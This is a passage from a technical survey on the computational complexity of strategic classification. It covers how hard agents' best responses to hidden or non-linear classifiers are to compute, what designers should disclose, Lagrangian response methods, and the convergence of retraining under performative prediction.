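The lower bound holds even in the plane, although 20 linear classifiers there need only 211 calls. The hard instance's 20 classifiers accept scattered points and produce 352,717 different combinations of passes and failures, whereas 20 straight lines produce at most 211. Low dimension therefore reduces the number of calls only if the boundaries are also simple. Simple boundaries can be curved, since 20 circles cut the plane into at most 382 regions.

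The results also differ in what the agent knows. The region-counting algorithm uses the equations of the boundaries, while the lower bound applies to agents who learn about the classifiers only from the oracle. For linear classifiers and straight-line distance, this difference disappears after n calls, one per classifier. The line from the agent to the nearest point on a boundary is perpendicular to that boundary, so one call reveals the boundary's equation. Once the agent has all n equations, it can compute every projection without the oracle. For linear classifiers, running time is therefore a better measure of difficulty than the number of calls.

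Both results assume a finite list. In the published version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues suggest that an agent with an infinite list can ignore classifiers with very low probability. This fails if the agent thinks a threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 6 and 7, because each threshold then has probability zero. The agent can instead draw classifiers at random from its prior. For linear classifiers, a sample of order d/ε² is enough to estimate the chance of passing at every point to within ε, by the same theory that gives the sample bounds in PAC learning.

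### Linear classifiers with many features

Finding the best response to linear classifiers is NP-hard when the number of features grows. If the classifiers are equally likely and the cost of moving is low enough, the agent wants to pass as many as possible, which means satisfying as many as possible of n linear inequalities. This is the maximum feasible subsystem problem, which *A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2009) notes is NP-hard and also hard to approximate.

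*The parameterized complexity of some geometric problems in unbounded dimension* (Giannopoulos, Knauer and Rote, 2009) gives a reduction that carries over directly to agents. It starts from the problem of finding, among n people, k who are all friends with each other. The agent has k features, one for each place in the group, and each feature's value is the number assigned to the person in that place.

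- For each place i and each person v, one classifier accepts xᵢ ≥ v and another accepts xᵢ ≤ v. The agent always passes at least one of them, and passes both only if xᵢ = v.
- For each pair of places i and j and each two friends u and v, in either order, two classifiers do the same for the equation (xᵢ − u) + n(xⱼ − v) = 0. If the features are whole numbers from 1 to n, the equation holds only when xᵢ = u and xⱼ = v.

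The agent can get at most one extra pass for each place and one for each pair of places, and it gets all of them only if its features name k people who are all friends with one another. Suppose the agent starts at the origin and moving to any such point costs less than one extra pass is worth. Its best response then names such a group whenever one exists.

The number of features equals k, so the problem is W[1]-hard in d. No algorithm can avoid an exponent that grows with d unless all W[1] problems are fixed-parameter tractable. The paper also shows that the exponent must grow in proportion to d if the exponential-time hypothesis holds.

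### Settling for a nearly best response

Cohen and colleagues remark that their hidden-set proof also rules out approximation. It does rule out guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the best payoff, because only the extra point has a positive payoff. But that payoff is less than 1/n, so with 20 classifiers, an agent who stays put and makes no calls comes within 0.05 of the best payoff.

With a different arrangement of points, the search is worthwhile but still exponentially long. For each set of k classifiers, place a point that exactly those classifiers accept at a distance of k/n, so that its payoff is zero. Then choose a hidden set of n/2 classifiers at random and add one more point that exactly this set accepts, at a distance of ¼ and with a payoff of ¼. The oracle has to return the extra point only if the agent asks for a point accepted by more than n/4 classifiers, all from the hidden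 set. With 100 classifiers, the chance that a given 26 all belong to the hidden 50 is about 1 in 5.8 billion. The agent needs nearly 4 billion calls to find the extra point with probability 2/3, and the number grows roughly as 2^(0.31n). Even coming within 0.2 of the best payoff can therefore take exponentially many calls.

The agent's problem is also hard to approximate when the classifiers are linear and have many features. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) proves that, given a set of labeled points, it is NP-hard to tell whether some linear classifier gets nearly all of them right or none gets more than slightly over half. In the agent's problem, the agent's features correspond to the weights, and each classifier on its list corresponds to a labeled point. If the agent loses little by moving, it is therefore NP-hard to tell whether it can pass nearly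 all the classifiers or barely more than half. Passing half is easy in these instances because the boundaries all lie very close to the agent's starting point. Moving far enough in a random direction, or else in the opposite one, passes at least half the classifiers.

### When passing one test makes the next cheaper

The search becomes easy again if preparing to pass one classifier helps an agent pass the others. Let c(x, S) be the lowest cost of passing every classifier in a set S. Cohen and colleagues call a cost submodular for a list of classifiers if the extra cost of passing one more classifier never rises as S grows. Their example is a student who prepares for tests in probability, statistics and combinatorics.

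Under this condition, a classifier that is worth adding to a set is also worth adding to any larger set. The agent's payoff is then the negative of a submodular function, and efficient methods exist for minimizing such functions. One method, by El Halabi and Jegelka, comes within ε of the best payoff after about n/ε² oracle calls, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 40 classifiers and ε = 0.05, n/ε² is 16,000, compared with 138 billion candidate sets in the hidden-set problem. Other methods find the exact best response, but the number of calls they need grows as a higher power of n.

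The condition depends on the classifiers as well as the cost. Suppose an agent at the origin faces the tests x₁ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≥ 1, and cost is straight-line distance. Passing either test costs 1, but passing both costs only 1.41. If the tests are instead x₁ ≥ 1 and x₁ ≤ −1, passing either still costs 1, but no point passes both, so the condition fails. It also fails in the hidden-set instance, where an agent who passes one classifier can pass n/2 − 2 more at no extra cost, but passing the next one usually costs another 2ε.

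Upward thresholds on a single score always satisfy the condition when cost is distance. The agent hardly needs the algorithm then, because it only has to compare staying put with moving up to one of the n thresholds.

### What the designer should reveal

In the model of Cohen and colleagues, the designer has a fixed classifier and can influence what agents believe about it by announcing a set of classifiers that includes it. Agents rule out every classifier outside the set and rescale the probabilities of the rest. For example, a lender might announce that it ignores collateral.

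Keeping agents uncertain can greatly improve accuracy. In the earlier example with scores between 0 and 2, agents qualify at 1.9, and the best public threshold, 2, has an accuracy of 0.55. Now suppose agents think the threshold is 1.8 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. An agent below 1.8 won't go as far as 2, because moving from 1.8 to 2 costs 0.2 and raises its chance of acceptance by only 0.1. An agent already above 1.8 also gains only 0.1 by moving to 2, so it moves only if it starts above 1.9. Exactly the qualified agents end up at 2, so a threshold of 2 now has an accuracy of 1.

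The designer gets this result by revealing nothing, since these two thresholds are the only ones the agents considered possible. In another example from the paper, a partial announcement does better than either publishing the threshold or staying silent. Half the agents are unqualified and have a score of 0, and the other half are qualified and have a score of 0.4. The agents think the threshold is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.7, with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 respectively, and it is actually 0.5.

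| Announcement | Agents at 0 move to | Agents at 0.4 move to | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "0.5" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| None | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| "0.1 or 0.5" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Finding the best announcement is NP-hard for arbitrary priors, even with a single score. The proof is another reduction from the partition problem. For the earlier list 3, 1, 2, 2, agents qualify at 0 and the true threshold is 2/3, to which agents assign probability ½. They divide the other half among four decoy thresholds above 100, in the proportions 3 : 1 : 2 : 2. No agent near 0 will aim for a decoy, but each decoy the designer mentions lowers ρ, the probability that agents assign to the true threshold.

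Agents move to 2/3 if they are less than ρ below it. The designer wants ρ to be exactly 2/3, so that agents above 0 move and the rest don't. ρ equals 2/3 when the mentioned decoys have a total probability of ¼, since ½/(½ + ¼) = 2/3. The designer must therefore find decoys that make up exactly half the total, such as 3 and 1.

In the paper's version, scores are spread evenly from −1,000 to 1,000, so even the worst announcement loses only 1/6,000 in accuracy. But the loss can be large with other populations. If half the agents are just below 0 and half just above, the best accuracy is 1 when the list has an equal split and ½ when it doesn't. Like the partition problem, this problem is hard only when the numbers in the list have many digits.

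The designer's problem is easy when agents have uniform priors. Suppose agents qualify at 6, the threshold is 6.5, and agents think it is equally likely to be anywhere from 6.2 to 7.1. If the designer publishes 6.5, everyone above 5.5 gets in. If the designer instead announces that the threshold is between 6.4 and 7, everyone between 6 and 7 moves up to 7 to be safe, and no one below 6 finds that worthwhile, so accuracy is perfect. In general, the top of the announced range should be as close as possible to one budget above the qualification level. If the range is 1 or wider, nobody moves, because each extra point costs at least as much as the added chance of acceptance is worth. The designer therefore needs to compare only the best range narrower than 1 with a range that is 1 or wider.

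Cohen and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for a uniform prior over n separate thresholds. If the designer announces m thresholds, each has probability 1/m. An agent gains by moving up to a threshold t, passing j more thresholds on the way, only if it starts less than j/m below t. The lowest starting score that gets accepted therefore always has the form t − j/m, which leaves at most n³ possibilities. For each one, the algorithm constructs an announcement that produces it, if one exists, and keeps the most accurate announcement.

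With a single score, being vague about the threshold never gets anyone accepted who would be rejected under full disclosure, because a published threshold lets agents guarantee acceptance with the least effort. A designer who mainly wants to avoid rejecting qualified agents should therefore publish the classifier. Vagueness can help a designer who is more worried about accepting unqualified agents.

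Choosing the classifier and the announcement together helps the designer even more. Hikri and Rosenfeld tested this on simulated data with two features and cautious agents. A single published linear classifier was 88.4% accurate. Accuracy rose to 94.5% when the designer announced two possible classifiers, and to 99.2% with three. The extra classifiers changed which agents moved, producing the effect of a curved boundary.

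These gains depend on agents not asking why the designer chose a particular announcement. Cohen and colleagues' published version gives an example with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, qualification at 0.15, and two equally likely thresholds, 0.1 and 0.9. If the threshold is 0.1, accuracy is 0.85 whether the designer publishes it or mentions both. If the threshold is 0.9, accuracy is 0.85 when the designer publishes it but 0.75 when the designer mentions both. (The paper gives 0.5 for the last figure, but the conclusion is the same.) Agents who hear both thresholds can therefore infer that the real one is 0.1.

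Similar reasoning undermines the example in which accuracy rose from 0.55 to 1. A threshold of 1.8 would have an accuracy of at most 0.5 in that example, so agents who know what the designer wants can conclude that the threshold is 2. Accuracy then falls back to 0.55.

### Whether difficulty protects the designer

The lower bound, under which a best response can take billions of oracle calls, is only weak evidence that a designer could prevent gaming by keeping agents unsure among many complicated classifiers. It describes the worst case, and an agent only needs a profitable move, not the best one. For example, an agent who is 90% sure of one classifier can ignore the others and come within 0.1 of the best payoff with a single call. With n + 1 calls, an agent unsure among n classifiers can find the lowest-cost way to pass each one separately and the lowest-cost way to pass all of them.

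A classifier that is hard to respond to can also exclude qualified agents. If they can't work out how to meet a raised threshold, the designer wrongly rejects them, while unqualified agents with good advisers may still be accepted. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025) finds that the amount of information a designer reveals affects groups differently. When agents take a noisy report of the classifier at face value, the disparity between groups can be smallest at an intermediate level of transparency.

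The designer also needs to predict what agents will do. If best responses are too hard to compute, the designer can't compute a candidate classifier's accuracy either. If agents use rules of thumb instead, a classifier chosen for its accuracy against best responses may do badly.

The advantage of hiding a classifier may not last. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, tested hidden decision trees against agents who share their results. The designer used one fixed tree and revealed either nothing or a set of candidates chosen by Cohen and colleagues' criterion. Agents reported whether they had passed, with 5% of reports wrong, and later agents used these reports to update their beliefs. On credit card fraud data, hiding the tree worked well at first, but the advantage was gone within 100 reports. On two other data sets, the initial advantage was larger,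 but it also disappeared as reports accumulated. The agents always computed exact best responses, so the initial advantage came from their ignorance of the tree, not from difficulty in computing.

Hiding a classifier that changes over time can also backfire. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers agents who know only past classifiers and respond to a weighted average of them. The designer's mistakes can increase by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how long agents' memories last (a factor of ten for γ = 0.9).

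Geary and Gouk propose a form of uncertainty that agents can't resolve by sharing results. The designer publishes two trees and flips a coin to choose which one to use for each agent. Suppose an agent can pass either tree at a cost of 0.6 but needs 1.2 to pass both. If the designer used only one tree, the agent would game it and be certain of acceptance. With the coin flip, passing one tree gives only a 50% chance of acceptance, which isn't worth 0.6, and passing both costs more than acceptance is worth, so the agent doesn't game either tree. At intermediate gaming costs, such pairs were up to 8, 13 and 15 percentage points more accurate than the best single tree on the three data sets. The cost of passing both trees deters the agent, whose computation is easy because two trees allow only four combinations of passing and failing.

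## Non-linear classifiers, where manipulation is hard to predict

When a classifier is linear, a formula gives each agent's best response. When it is a neural network or a polynomial, the designer usually has to search for the response, and the search can be so hard that the designer can't even measure how accurate a given classifier will be after agents respond.

A non-linear classifier computes a score h(x) and accepts x when h(x) ≥ 0, so a rejected agent looks for the lowest-cost point with a score of at least 0. This search is easy if the accepted region is convex and the cost is a norm, because small improving steps then lead to the best point. It is also easy if the rejected region is convex with k flat faces, because the agent can apply the linear formula to each face and choose the lowest-cost result. But with most curved boundaries, neither region is convex, and an agent can get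 stuck at an accepted point that has a lower cost than its neighbors but not the lowest cost overall.

### Searching for one accepted point

Engineers who verify neural networks face the same problem when they ask whether any input in a given range produces a given output. Katz and colleagues stated in *Reluplex* (2017) that this question is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, which turn an input t into max(0, t). In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in the proof. For example, one component was meant to force each input close to 0 or 1 but allowed every value in between. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer.

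Their proof turns a 3SAT formula with n variables into a network with n inputs and the score

Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ max(0, 1 − total of the clause's three literals).

The first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses, and "not x" counts as 1 − x. Suppose an agent starts with every feature at ½ and can change each feature by up to ½. The first sum is at most n/2, which it reaches only if every feature is 0 or 1. In that case, the second sum is the number of false clauses. The agent can therefore reach a score of n/2 exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

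For the earlier formula (x or y or z), (not x or y or not z), (not x or not y or z), the agent starts at (½, ½, ½) with a score of 0. At (1, 1, 1) its score is 1.5, but at (0, 0, 0) it is only 0.5, because the first clause is false. Near the starting point, raising or lowering any feature improves the score equally, so the agent can't tell from small steps which corner to aim for.

Since this agent wants the positive label, the result applies directly to strategic classification. The designer's sample can be a single unqualified agent at this point, with the cutoff set to n/2. The strategic error is then 1 if the formula can be satisfied and 0 if it can't, so even evaluating a classifier is NP-hard. Ties don't matter, because the best reachable score for an unsatisfiable formula is at most n/2 − 1. The same network works for straight-line distance, with a reach of √n/2.

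The difficulty comes from the number of ReLU units. Once the agent knows which units have positive inputs, the network is linear, and finding the best point is a routine convex problem. Trying every case takes about a million such problems for 20 units and about 10⁷⁷ for 256. *Reluplex* searches the cases more efficiently. In 2017 it could analyze an aircraft collision-avoidance system's networks, which were ten times larger than those earlier exact methods could handle.

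For some costs, manipulation is hard to predict even when the classifier is a polynomial of degree 2. Suppose each feature represents a person in a social network, and the score is the sum of −xᵢxⱼ over all friendships. An agent at 0 who can change every feature by up to 1 can maximize its score by setting each feature to 1 or −1, which splits the people into two groups. Each friendship between the groups adds 1 to the score and each friendship within a group subtracts 1, so the best split separates the most pairs of friends. Finding that split is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. If the cost is straight-line distance, however, the agent can reach the points in a ball, and standard methods maximize any degree-2 polynomial over a ball in polynomial time.

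### From finding manipulations to training

Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, studied the training problem for adversarial preferences, where each agent wants the opposite of its true label. Without gaming, fitting a degree-2 polynomial is easy in the realizable case, because the score is linear in the polynomial's coefficients. But suppose agents can change every feature by up to δ. Then, for any ε below ¼, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish samples from two kinds of population: those that some degree-2 polynomial classifies perfectly, and those on which every such polynomial has an error above ε. (This assumes that some problems in NP have no fast randomized algorithm.)

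They also give an approximate method based on semidefinite programming. It searches for a manipulation by replacing each feature with a vector, which makes the problem convex, and then uses randomness to convert the vectors back to numbers. For n features, the search either finds a manipulation of size at most a constant times δ√(log n) or proves that none of size δ exists. The designer can train the classifier by using this search in the same ellipsoid method that fits linear classifiers to adversarial agents, because correctly classifying a given point is a linear constraint on the polynomial's coefficients.

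If some degree-2 polynomial withstands all moves of size δ, the trained one withstands moves smaller by a factor of order √(log n). In general, this reduction is only as large as the search's approximation factor. For straight-line distance the search is essentially exact, so the designer can train degree-2 polynomials efficiently with almost no loss of robustness.

Montasser and colleagues show that their method for linear classifiers extends to any classifier that is linear in fixed functions of the features, given an efficient way to separate points from the image, under those functions, of the set each agent can reach. Neither theorem covers neural networks, because their scores aren't linear in their weights.

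As with linear classifiers, only part of this carries over if every agent wants the positive label, because the condition for classifying a qualified agent correctly is then no longer convex. The designer could make the problem convex again by requiring the classifier to accept qualified agents without a move, but this requirement may be impossible to meet. In the first example, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 10 and qualification at 6, no threshold both accepts everyone above 6 without a move and keeps out everyone just below.

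The hardness of training also partly carries over. Awasthi and colleagues first prove it for a learner that must make no errors on a constructed sample. The sample's labeled points ensure that any correct polynomial is close to a particular one, and the proof then uses a single unqualified agent's ability to move. This version therefore also holds when unqualified agents want acceptance and qualified agents are indifferent and don't move. The proof doesn't cover populations in which everyone can move equally far, because letting qualified agents move weakens the conditions that determine the polynomial.

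### Boundaries that no classifier can produce

Unlimited computing power wouldn't remove every obstacle. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, by Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, examines how gaming changes the shape of a boundary when agents can move a straight-line distance of up to α. After gaming, a classifier accepts everyone who started within α of an accepted point. With α = 1, an accepted disk of radius 1 grows to radius 2, a rejected disk of radius 3 shrinks to radius 2, and a rejected disk with a radius below 1 disappears.

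The general rule uses the boundary's curvature κ, which is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits the boundary best at a given point. It is positive where the boundary curves around the accepted region and negative where it curves around the rejected region. Gaming changes κ to

κ / (1 + ακ).

The resulting curvature never exceeds 1/α, so sharp corners of the accepted region become round. Parts of the boundary where κ is below −1/α don't affect who is accepted. After gaming, the accepted region of a published classifier can never fit inside a ball of radius less than α.

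Neural networks can approximate practically any boundary when agents don't move, but they lose this ability when agents do. Suppose agents are at the whole numbers on a line and their labels alternate. A flexible classifier could label them all correctly without gaming, but with gaming no classifier has an accuracy above ½ + 1/⌊2α + 1⌋, which is about 55% for α = 10. Raising the cutoff fully compensates for gaming when classifiers are linear, but no adjustment does in this example.

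Gaming can raise or lower a family's VC dimension. If a family's classifiers differ only in which tiny disks they reject, gaming erases the differences, and the dimension can fall from infinity to 0. A finite dimension can't fall if the family includes every rescaled version of its classifiers, as polynomials and most kinds of neural network do. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld conjectured that gaming never makes a learnable family unlearnable when the cost function is a norm. The family of isolated points that Filmus and colleagues built on the real line is a counterexample, because gaming raises its dimension from 1 to infinity.

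Non-linear classifiers can still be worth using. In an experiment with two overlapping clusters of points, the best unrestricted classifier was not perfectly accurate under gaming, but it was clearly more accurate than the best linear one. The experiment used only 25 points per class because Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld found no polynomial-time way to compute the best unrestricted classifier.

### Early approximations

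Since exact responses are generally infeasible to compute, practical methods train against approximate ones. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), by Levanon and Rosenfeld, builds a differentiable optimization solver into training, so that a small change in the classifier produces a small change in the predicted responses. One of its experiments shows how much the response model matters. When agents could move only along a curved surface, a method that assumed they could move freely was 52% accurate, worse than the 89% of a baseline that ignored gaming. Levanon and Rosenfeld's method, which estimated the surface from data, reached 98%.

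Their next paper, *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022), avoids computing responses altogether for linear classifiers. Many learning methods minimize the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)), where y is the true label. If everyone wants acceptance, has a budget of 2 and pays the straight-line distance, the *strategic* hinge loss is

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b + 2‖w‖)).

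The added term, 2‖w‖, is the most an agent can raise its total. Adding it works better than applying the ordinary hinge loss to the features agents present. Agents who move stop at the cutoff, where the ordinary loss is always 1, so the designer can't tell how far below it they started. Suppose ‖w‖ = 1 and two unqualified agents start 0.5 and 1.5 below the cutoff. Both can get in by moving, and each then has an ordinary loss of 1. Their strategic losses are 2.5 and 1.5, which correctly shows that the first agent is harder to keep out. But the term 2‖w‖ comes from the linear formula, which a neural network doesn't have.

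For non-linear classifiers, a common simplification is to assume that the agent maximizes h(z) − c(x, z), with the score h(z) in place of the yes-or-no decision. This makes the agent's problem smooth, but the predicted move can be badly wrong. Suppose h(z) = z − 6 and c(x, z) = (z − x)²/2, so that an agent with a budget of 2 can move a distance of up to 2. Under the simplification, every agent moves up by exactly 1. An agent at 4.5 would stop at 5.5 and be rejected, although it could reach the threshold of 6, and an agent at 5.9 would go to 6.9, although 6 is enough. Multiplying h by 2 changes no decision but doubles the predicted move.

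### The Lagrangian method

Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, return to the agent's actual problem, which is to minimize c(x, z) subject to two constraints: the score h(z) must be at least a small margin γ, and the cost must be below 2. They combine these into a single expression, called a Lagrangian:

L = c(x, z) − μ₁(h(z) − γ) + μ₂(c(x, z) − 2).

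The nonnegative multipliers μ₁ and μ₂ penalize constraint violations. (The paper prints a plus sign before μ₁, which would reward rejection.) The algorithm repeatedly adjusts z by gradient descent to lower L and the multipliers by gradient ascent to raise it. While z is rejected, μ₁ grows and pushes z toward acceptance. Once z is safely inside the accepted region, μ₁ shrinks and the cost pulls z back. If we ignore the margin, the process settles at z = 6 with μ₁ = 1.5 for the agent at 4.5.

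Finally, the algorithm checks that z is accepted and costs less than 2. If either check fails, it predicts that the agent stays put.

The method finds the exact best response if every local optimum is also a global one. This holds when the cost is convex and h is concave, which makes the accepted region convex. The paper says that h should be convex, but then the accepted region can have separate parts. If h(z) = z² − 1, for example, the method may return −1 for an agent at 0.2, although 1 is closer. The method has no guarantee of finding the best response for a typical neural network. It may settle on a point with a higher cost than necessary or miss every accepted point that is worth its cost to the agent.

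To train a classifier with parameters θ, Geary and colleagues split the derivative of the loss into two parts. The direct part treats the presented features as fixed, and the indirect part measures how those features change with θ. At a solution, z and the multipliers satisfy a set of equations, and applying the implicit function theorem to them gives how fast the solution changes with θ. If the designer raises the cutoff in the example from 6 to 6.1, the agent at 4.5 moves to 6.1.

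For an agent who moves, however, the two parts cancel if the designer computes them exactly. The agent always stops where its score is γ, so a slightly different classifier changes where it stops but not its loss. The loss changes only when the move stops being worthwhile for the agent, and the derivative doesn't capture that jump. The strategic hinge loss avoids this same flatness. Geary and colleagues stop the inner search early and approximate the matrix inverse, so their computed gradient need not be zero. Their experiments therefore test this approximation, not the exact gradient.

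### Comparing methods without the true response

Geary and colleagues also propose a way to compare approximate responses when nobody knows the true one. They call a method reputable if it never predicts that an agent will successfully game the classifier when the agent couldn't. Any method that passes the two final checks is reputable, because each move it reports is one the agent could make.

A reputable method finds only agents who can game the classifier, but it may miss some of them. Suppose 100 agents can game it, and two reputable methods find 60 and 45 of them. The designer can tell that 60 is closer to the true total without knowing that total, because neither method overcounts. But the designer can't tell from the counts how many agents both methods missed.

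The experiments used nine data sets and neural networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. When the networks were trained without accounting for gaming, the Lagrangian search found more successful moves than the score-based substitute on eight of the nine data sets. On loan data from the Give Me Some Credit competition, for example, it found successful moves for 20.9% of agents, compared with 5.0% for the substitute.

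The Lagrangian search may still miss many moves. Geary and colleagues set the costs so that agents at about half of all points could game a linear classifier, but in their tests on linear classifiers, the search found moves for between 0.3% and 38% of points. They don't report how many moves the exact formula finds on these data sets, which would show how many the search missed.

The next table gives the accuracy, in percent, of four training methods after gaming. The second and third methods use only the direct part of the derivative.

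| Data set | Ignores gaming | Score-based response | Lagrangian response | Lagrangian response, both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customer churn | 80.8 | 67.6 | 81.3 | 85.5 |
| Credit card default | 81.6 | 81.3 | 82.2 | 82.5 |
| Employee | 74.9 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 76.9 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 61.2 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 64.2 |
| Houses | 93.3 | 93.2 | 95.1 | 96.0 |
| HR analytics | 78.8 | 80.3 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
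| Mobile | 62.2 | 63.6 | 86.0 | 64.5 |
| Statlog | 71.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
| Water quality | 60.1 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 62.3 |

The full method is best on six of the nine data sets and ties on one. Geary and colleagues call it consistently better, but its lead over every alternative exceeds the margins of error only on bank churn, Give Me Some Credit and Houses. On the Mobile data, it is more than 21 points behind the simpler Lagrangian version. Training against the score-based response does worse than ignoring gaming on six data sets, so predicting agents' responses badly can again be worse than not predicting them at all.

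### What a missed move does to the measured error

All these accuracies rely on the same two approximate searches, so they may not match the accuracy after deployment. Suppose a classifier rejects 100 unqualified agents at their true features, and 30 of them can reach an accepted point, but the search finds such a point for only 10. The designer then expects 10 wrong acceptances and gets 30. When the search misses a move by a qualified agent, the designer counts that agent as wrongly rejected, although it will be accepted. The estimated total error can therefore be too low or too high, but the estimated number of unqualified agents accepted is never too high.

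Training a classifier against a search for manipulations can make the problem worse, because the classifier also scores well if manipulations exist but the search misses them. Awasthi and colleagues found signs of this in a network that recognizes handwritten digits and had been trained against a gradient-based search. They took 800 images for which that search found no manipulation, and their semidefinite search found one for 244 of them. The semidefinite search took about 200 seconds per attempt on a desktop computer.

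The table has a similar weakness, since two of the methods were trained against the Lagrangian search that was also used in evaluating them. A designer can get a more reliable estimate by testing with a search that wasn't used in training. Semidefinite relaxations and exact solvers can also prove that some agents have no successful move. The number of unqualified agents who will get in is then at least the number for whom a search finds a successful move, and at most the number for whom no proof rules one out.

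## Repeated retraining and local search as substitutes for the optimum

Instead of looking for the strategic optimum, many designers train a classifier, deploy it and retrain it on the data that come back, or they adjust it a little at a time and keep the changes that help. The goal of retraining is a classifier that further retraining would leave unchanged, and the goal of small adjustments is one that no small change improves. These goals are sometimes easier to reach than the optimum, which is NP-hard to find in general, but a classifier that meets them can be far less accurate.

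### Stable points

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced a general model of predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the model, deploying a classifier with parameters θ produces a data distribution D(θ). In strategic classification, D(θ) consists of the features that agents present in response to θ, together with their true labels.

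A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data it would produce. If the loss counts errors, this is the strategic optimum, which is a Stackelberg equilibrium because the designer takes the agents' response into account when choosing the model. A model is a stable point if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the stable model produces. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which the agents respond optimally to the classifier and the classifier is optimal for the features they present.

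A stable threshold can differ from the optimal one even in the simplest case. In the first example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, agents are qualified at 6 or above, and each can add up to 2 points. The optimal threshold is 8, but every threshold from 7 to 8 is stable. If the threshold is 7, agents with true scores between 5 and 7 all present a 7, and half of them are qualified. Everyone who presents more than 7 is qualified and everyone who presents less is unqualified, so no other rule does better on these data. Accuracy is 90%, compared with 100% at the optimum. Retraining raises lower thresholds because most of the agents who present exactly the threshold score are unqualified, but at 7 a higher threshold no longer improves accuracy on the data.

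### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model. Three quantities determine what counts as weak:

- L, the sensitivity, is the most that the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, the average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other.
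- β, the smoothness, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change.
- α, the strong convexity, is the least rate at which the slope of the loss rises as the parameters move.

If two models are a distance of 1 apart, the data they induce are at most L apart, so the slopes of the two retraining problems differ by at most Lβ. Since each slope rises by at least α per unit, the two retrained models are at most ρ = Lβ/α apart. When ρ is below 1, each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most ρ.

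Suppose the model is a single forecast θ, and publishing it makes the outcome 1 + Lθ. If the loss is half the squared error, α and β are both 1, so ρ = L. Retraining replaces θ with 1 + Lθ. If L = 0.5 and the first forecast is 0, the next ones are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and they approach 2, the forecast that matches the outcome it produces. Reducing the distance to the limit a hundredfold takes 7 rounds, compared with 44 if L = 0.9 and 459 if L = 0.99.

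At ρ = 1, retraining can fail to converge. If publishing a forecast θ makes the outcome −θ, retraining from a forecast of 3 alternates between −3 and 3 forever, although a forecast of 0 would be stable. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from both earlier and latest deployments converges for a broader class of problems. In this example, training on an equal mix of data from two successive rounds immediately gives a forecast of 0.

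Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can cycle if the loss is convex but not strongly convex, no matter how weakly the data respond. This matters for classification because a count of errors is neither smooth nor convex. The sensitivity condition can also fail. In the game of Hardt and colleagues, a tiny change in the threshold can make an agent at the edge of its budget jump by the whole budget, so L is infinite for a finite population.

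Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on strategic agents with a smoother model of behavior. They simulated 18,357 loan applicants who could change three of their ten features, trading off a lower predicted risk of default against a quadratic penalty for the change. Under this model, every applicant moves by the same amount, including those who would be accepted anyway. Retraining a logistic regression converged within a few rounds when the penalty was large, so that applicants moved only a little, and diverged when it was very small. Only the lowest sensitivity tested, 0.01, satisfied the condition ρ < 1. Retraining also converged at higher sensitivity, so the condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

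### Finding a stable point when ρ exceeds 1

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, by Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, shows that finding the stable point becomes computationally hard for any method, not just retraining, almost as soon as ρ exceeds 1.

A stable point always exists if the loss is convex and continuous, L is finite, and the permitted models form a closed, bounded convex set. The hardness of finding one is therefore described using the class PPAD rather than NP-hardness, which suits questions whose answer may be yes or no. PPAD contains search problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist by a particular kind of argument. Its standard problem concerns a vast network in which each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Given a node where a path starts, the task is to find the end of a path or another start. The first path has to end somewhere,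 but following it may take exponentially many steps.

Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is as hard as any problem in PPAD, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. However, the evidence for hardness is weaker than for NP-hard problems, because every PPAD problem is easy if P equals NP and might be easy even if P and NP differ.

The proof starts from a PPAD-complete problem. Each point θ in a d-dimensional cube has an arrow −(Aθ + b), for a given matrix A and vector b, and the task is to find a point where the arrow is nearly zero or the walls of the cube block it. Anagnostides and colleagues turn this into a prediction problem in which deploying θ produces data at θ − λ(Aθ + b), a short step along the arrow. With squared loss, retraining moves the model to the data, or to the nearest point of the cube if the data lie outside. The stable points are therefore exactly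 those where the arrow is zero or the walls block it.

The factor λ shortens the arrows, which brings ρ down to at most 1 + λ. But the shorter arrows are harder to detect, so the stable point is harder to recognize. Call a model ε-stable if, judging by the slope of the loss on its own data, switching to any other permitted model would improve the loss by at most ε. Finding an ε-stable model is PPAD-hard even when ρ is at most 1 + ε/0.0147, or about 1.07 for ε = 0.001. The result extends from cubes to other convex sets, including balls. For these sets it holds with as few as two parameters, but only when the required precision is exponentially fine.

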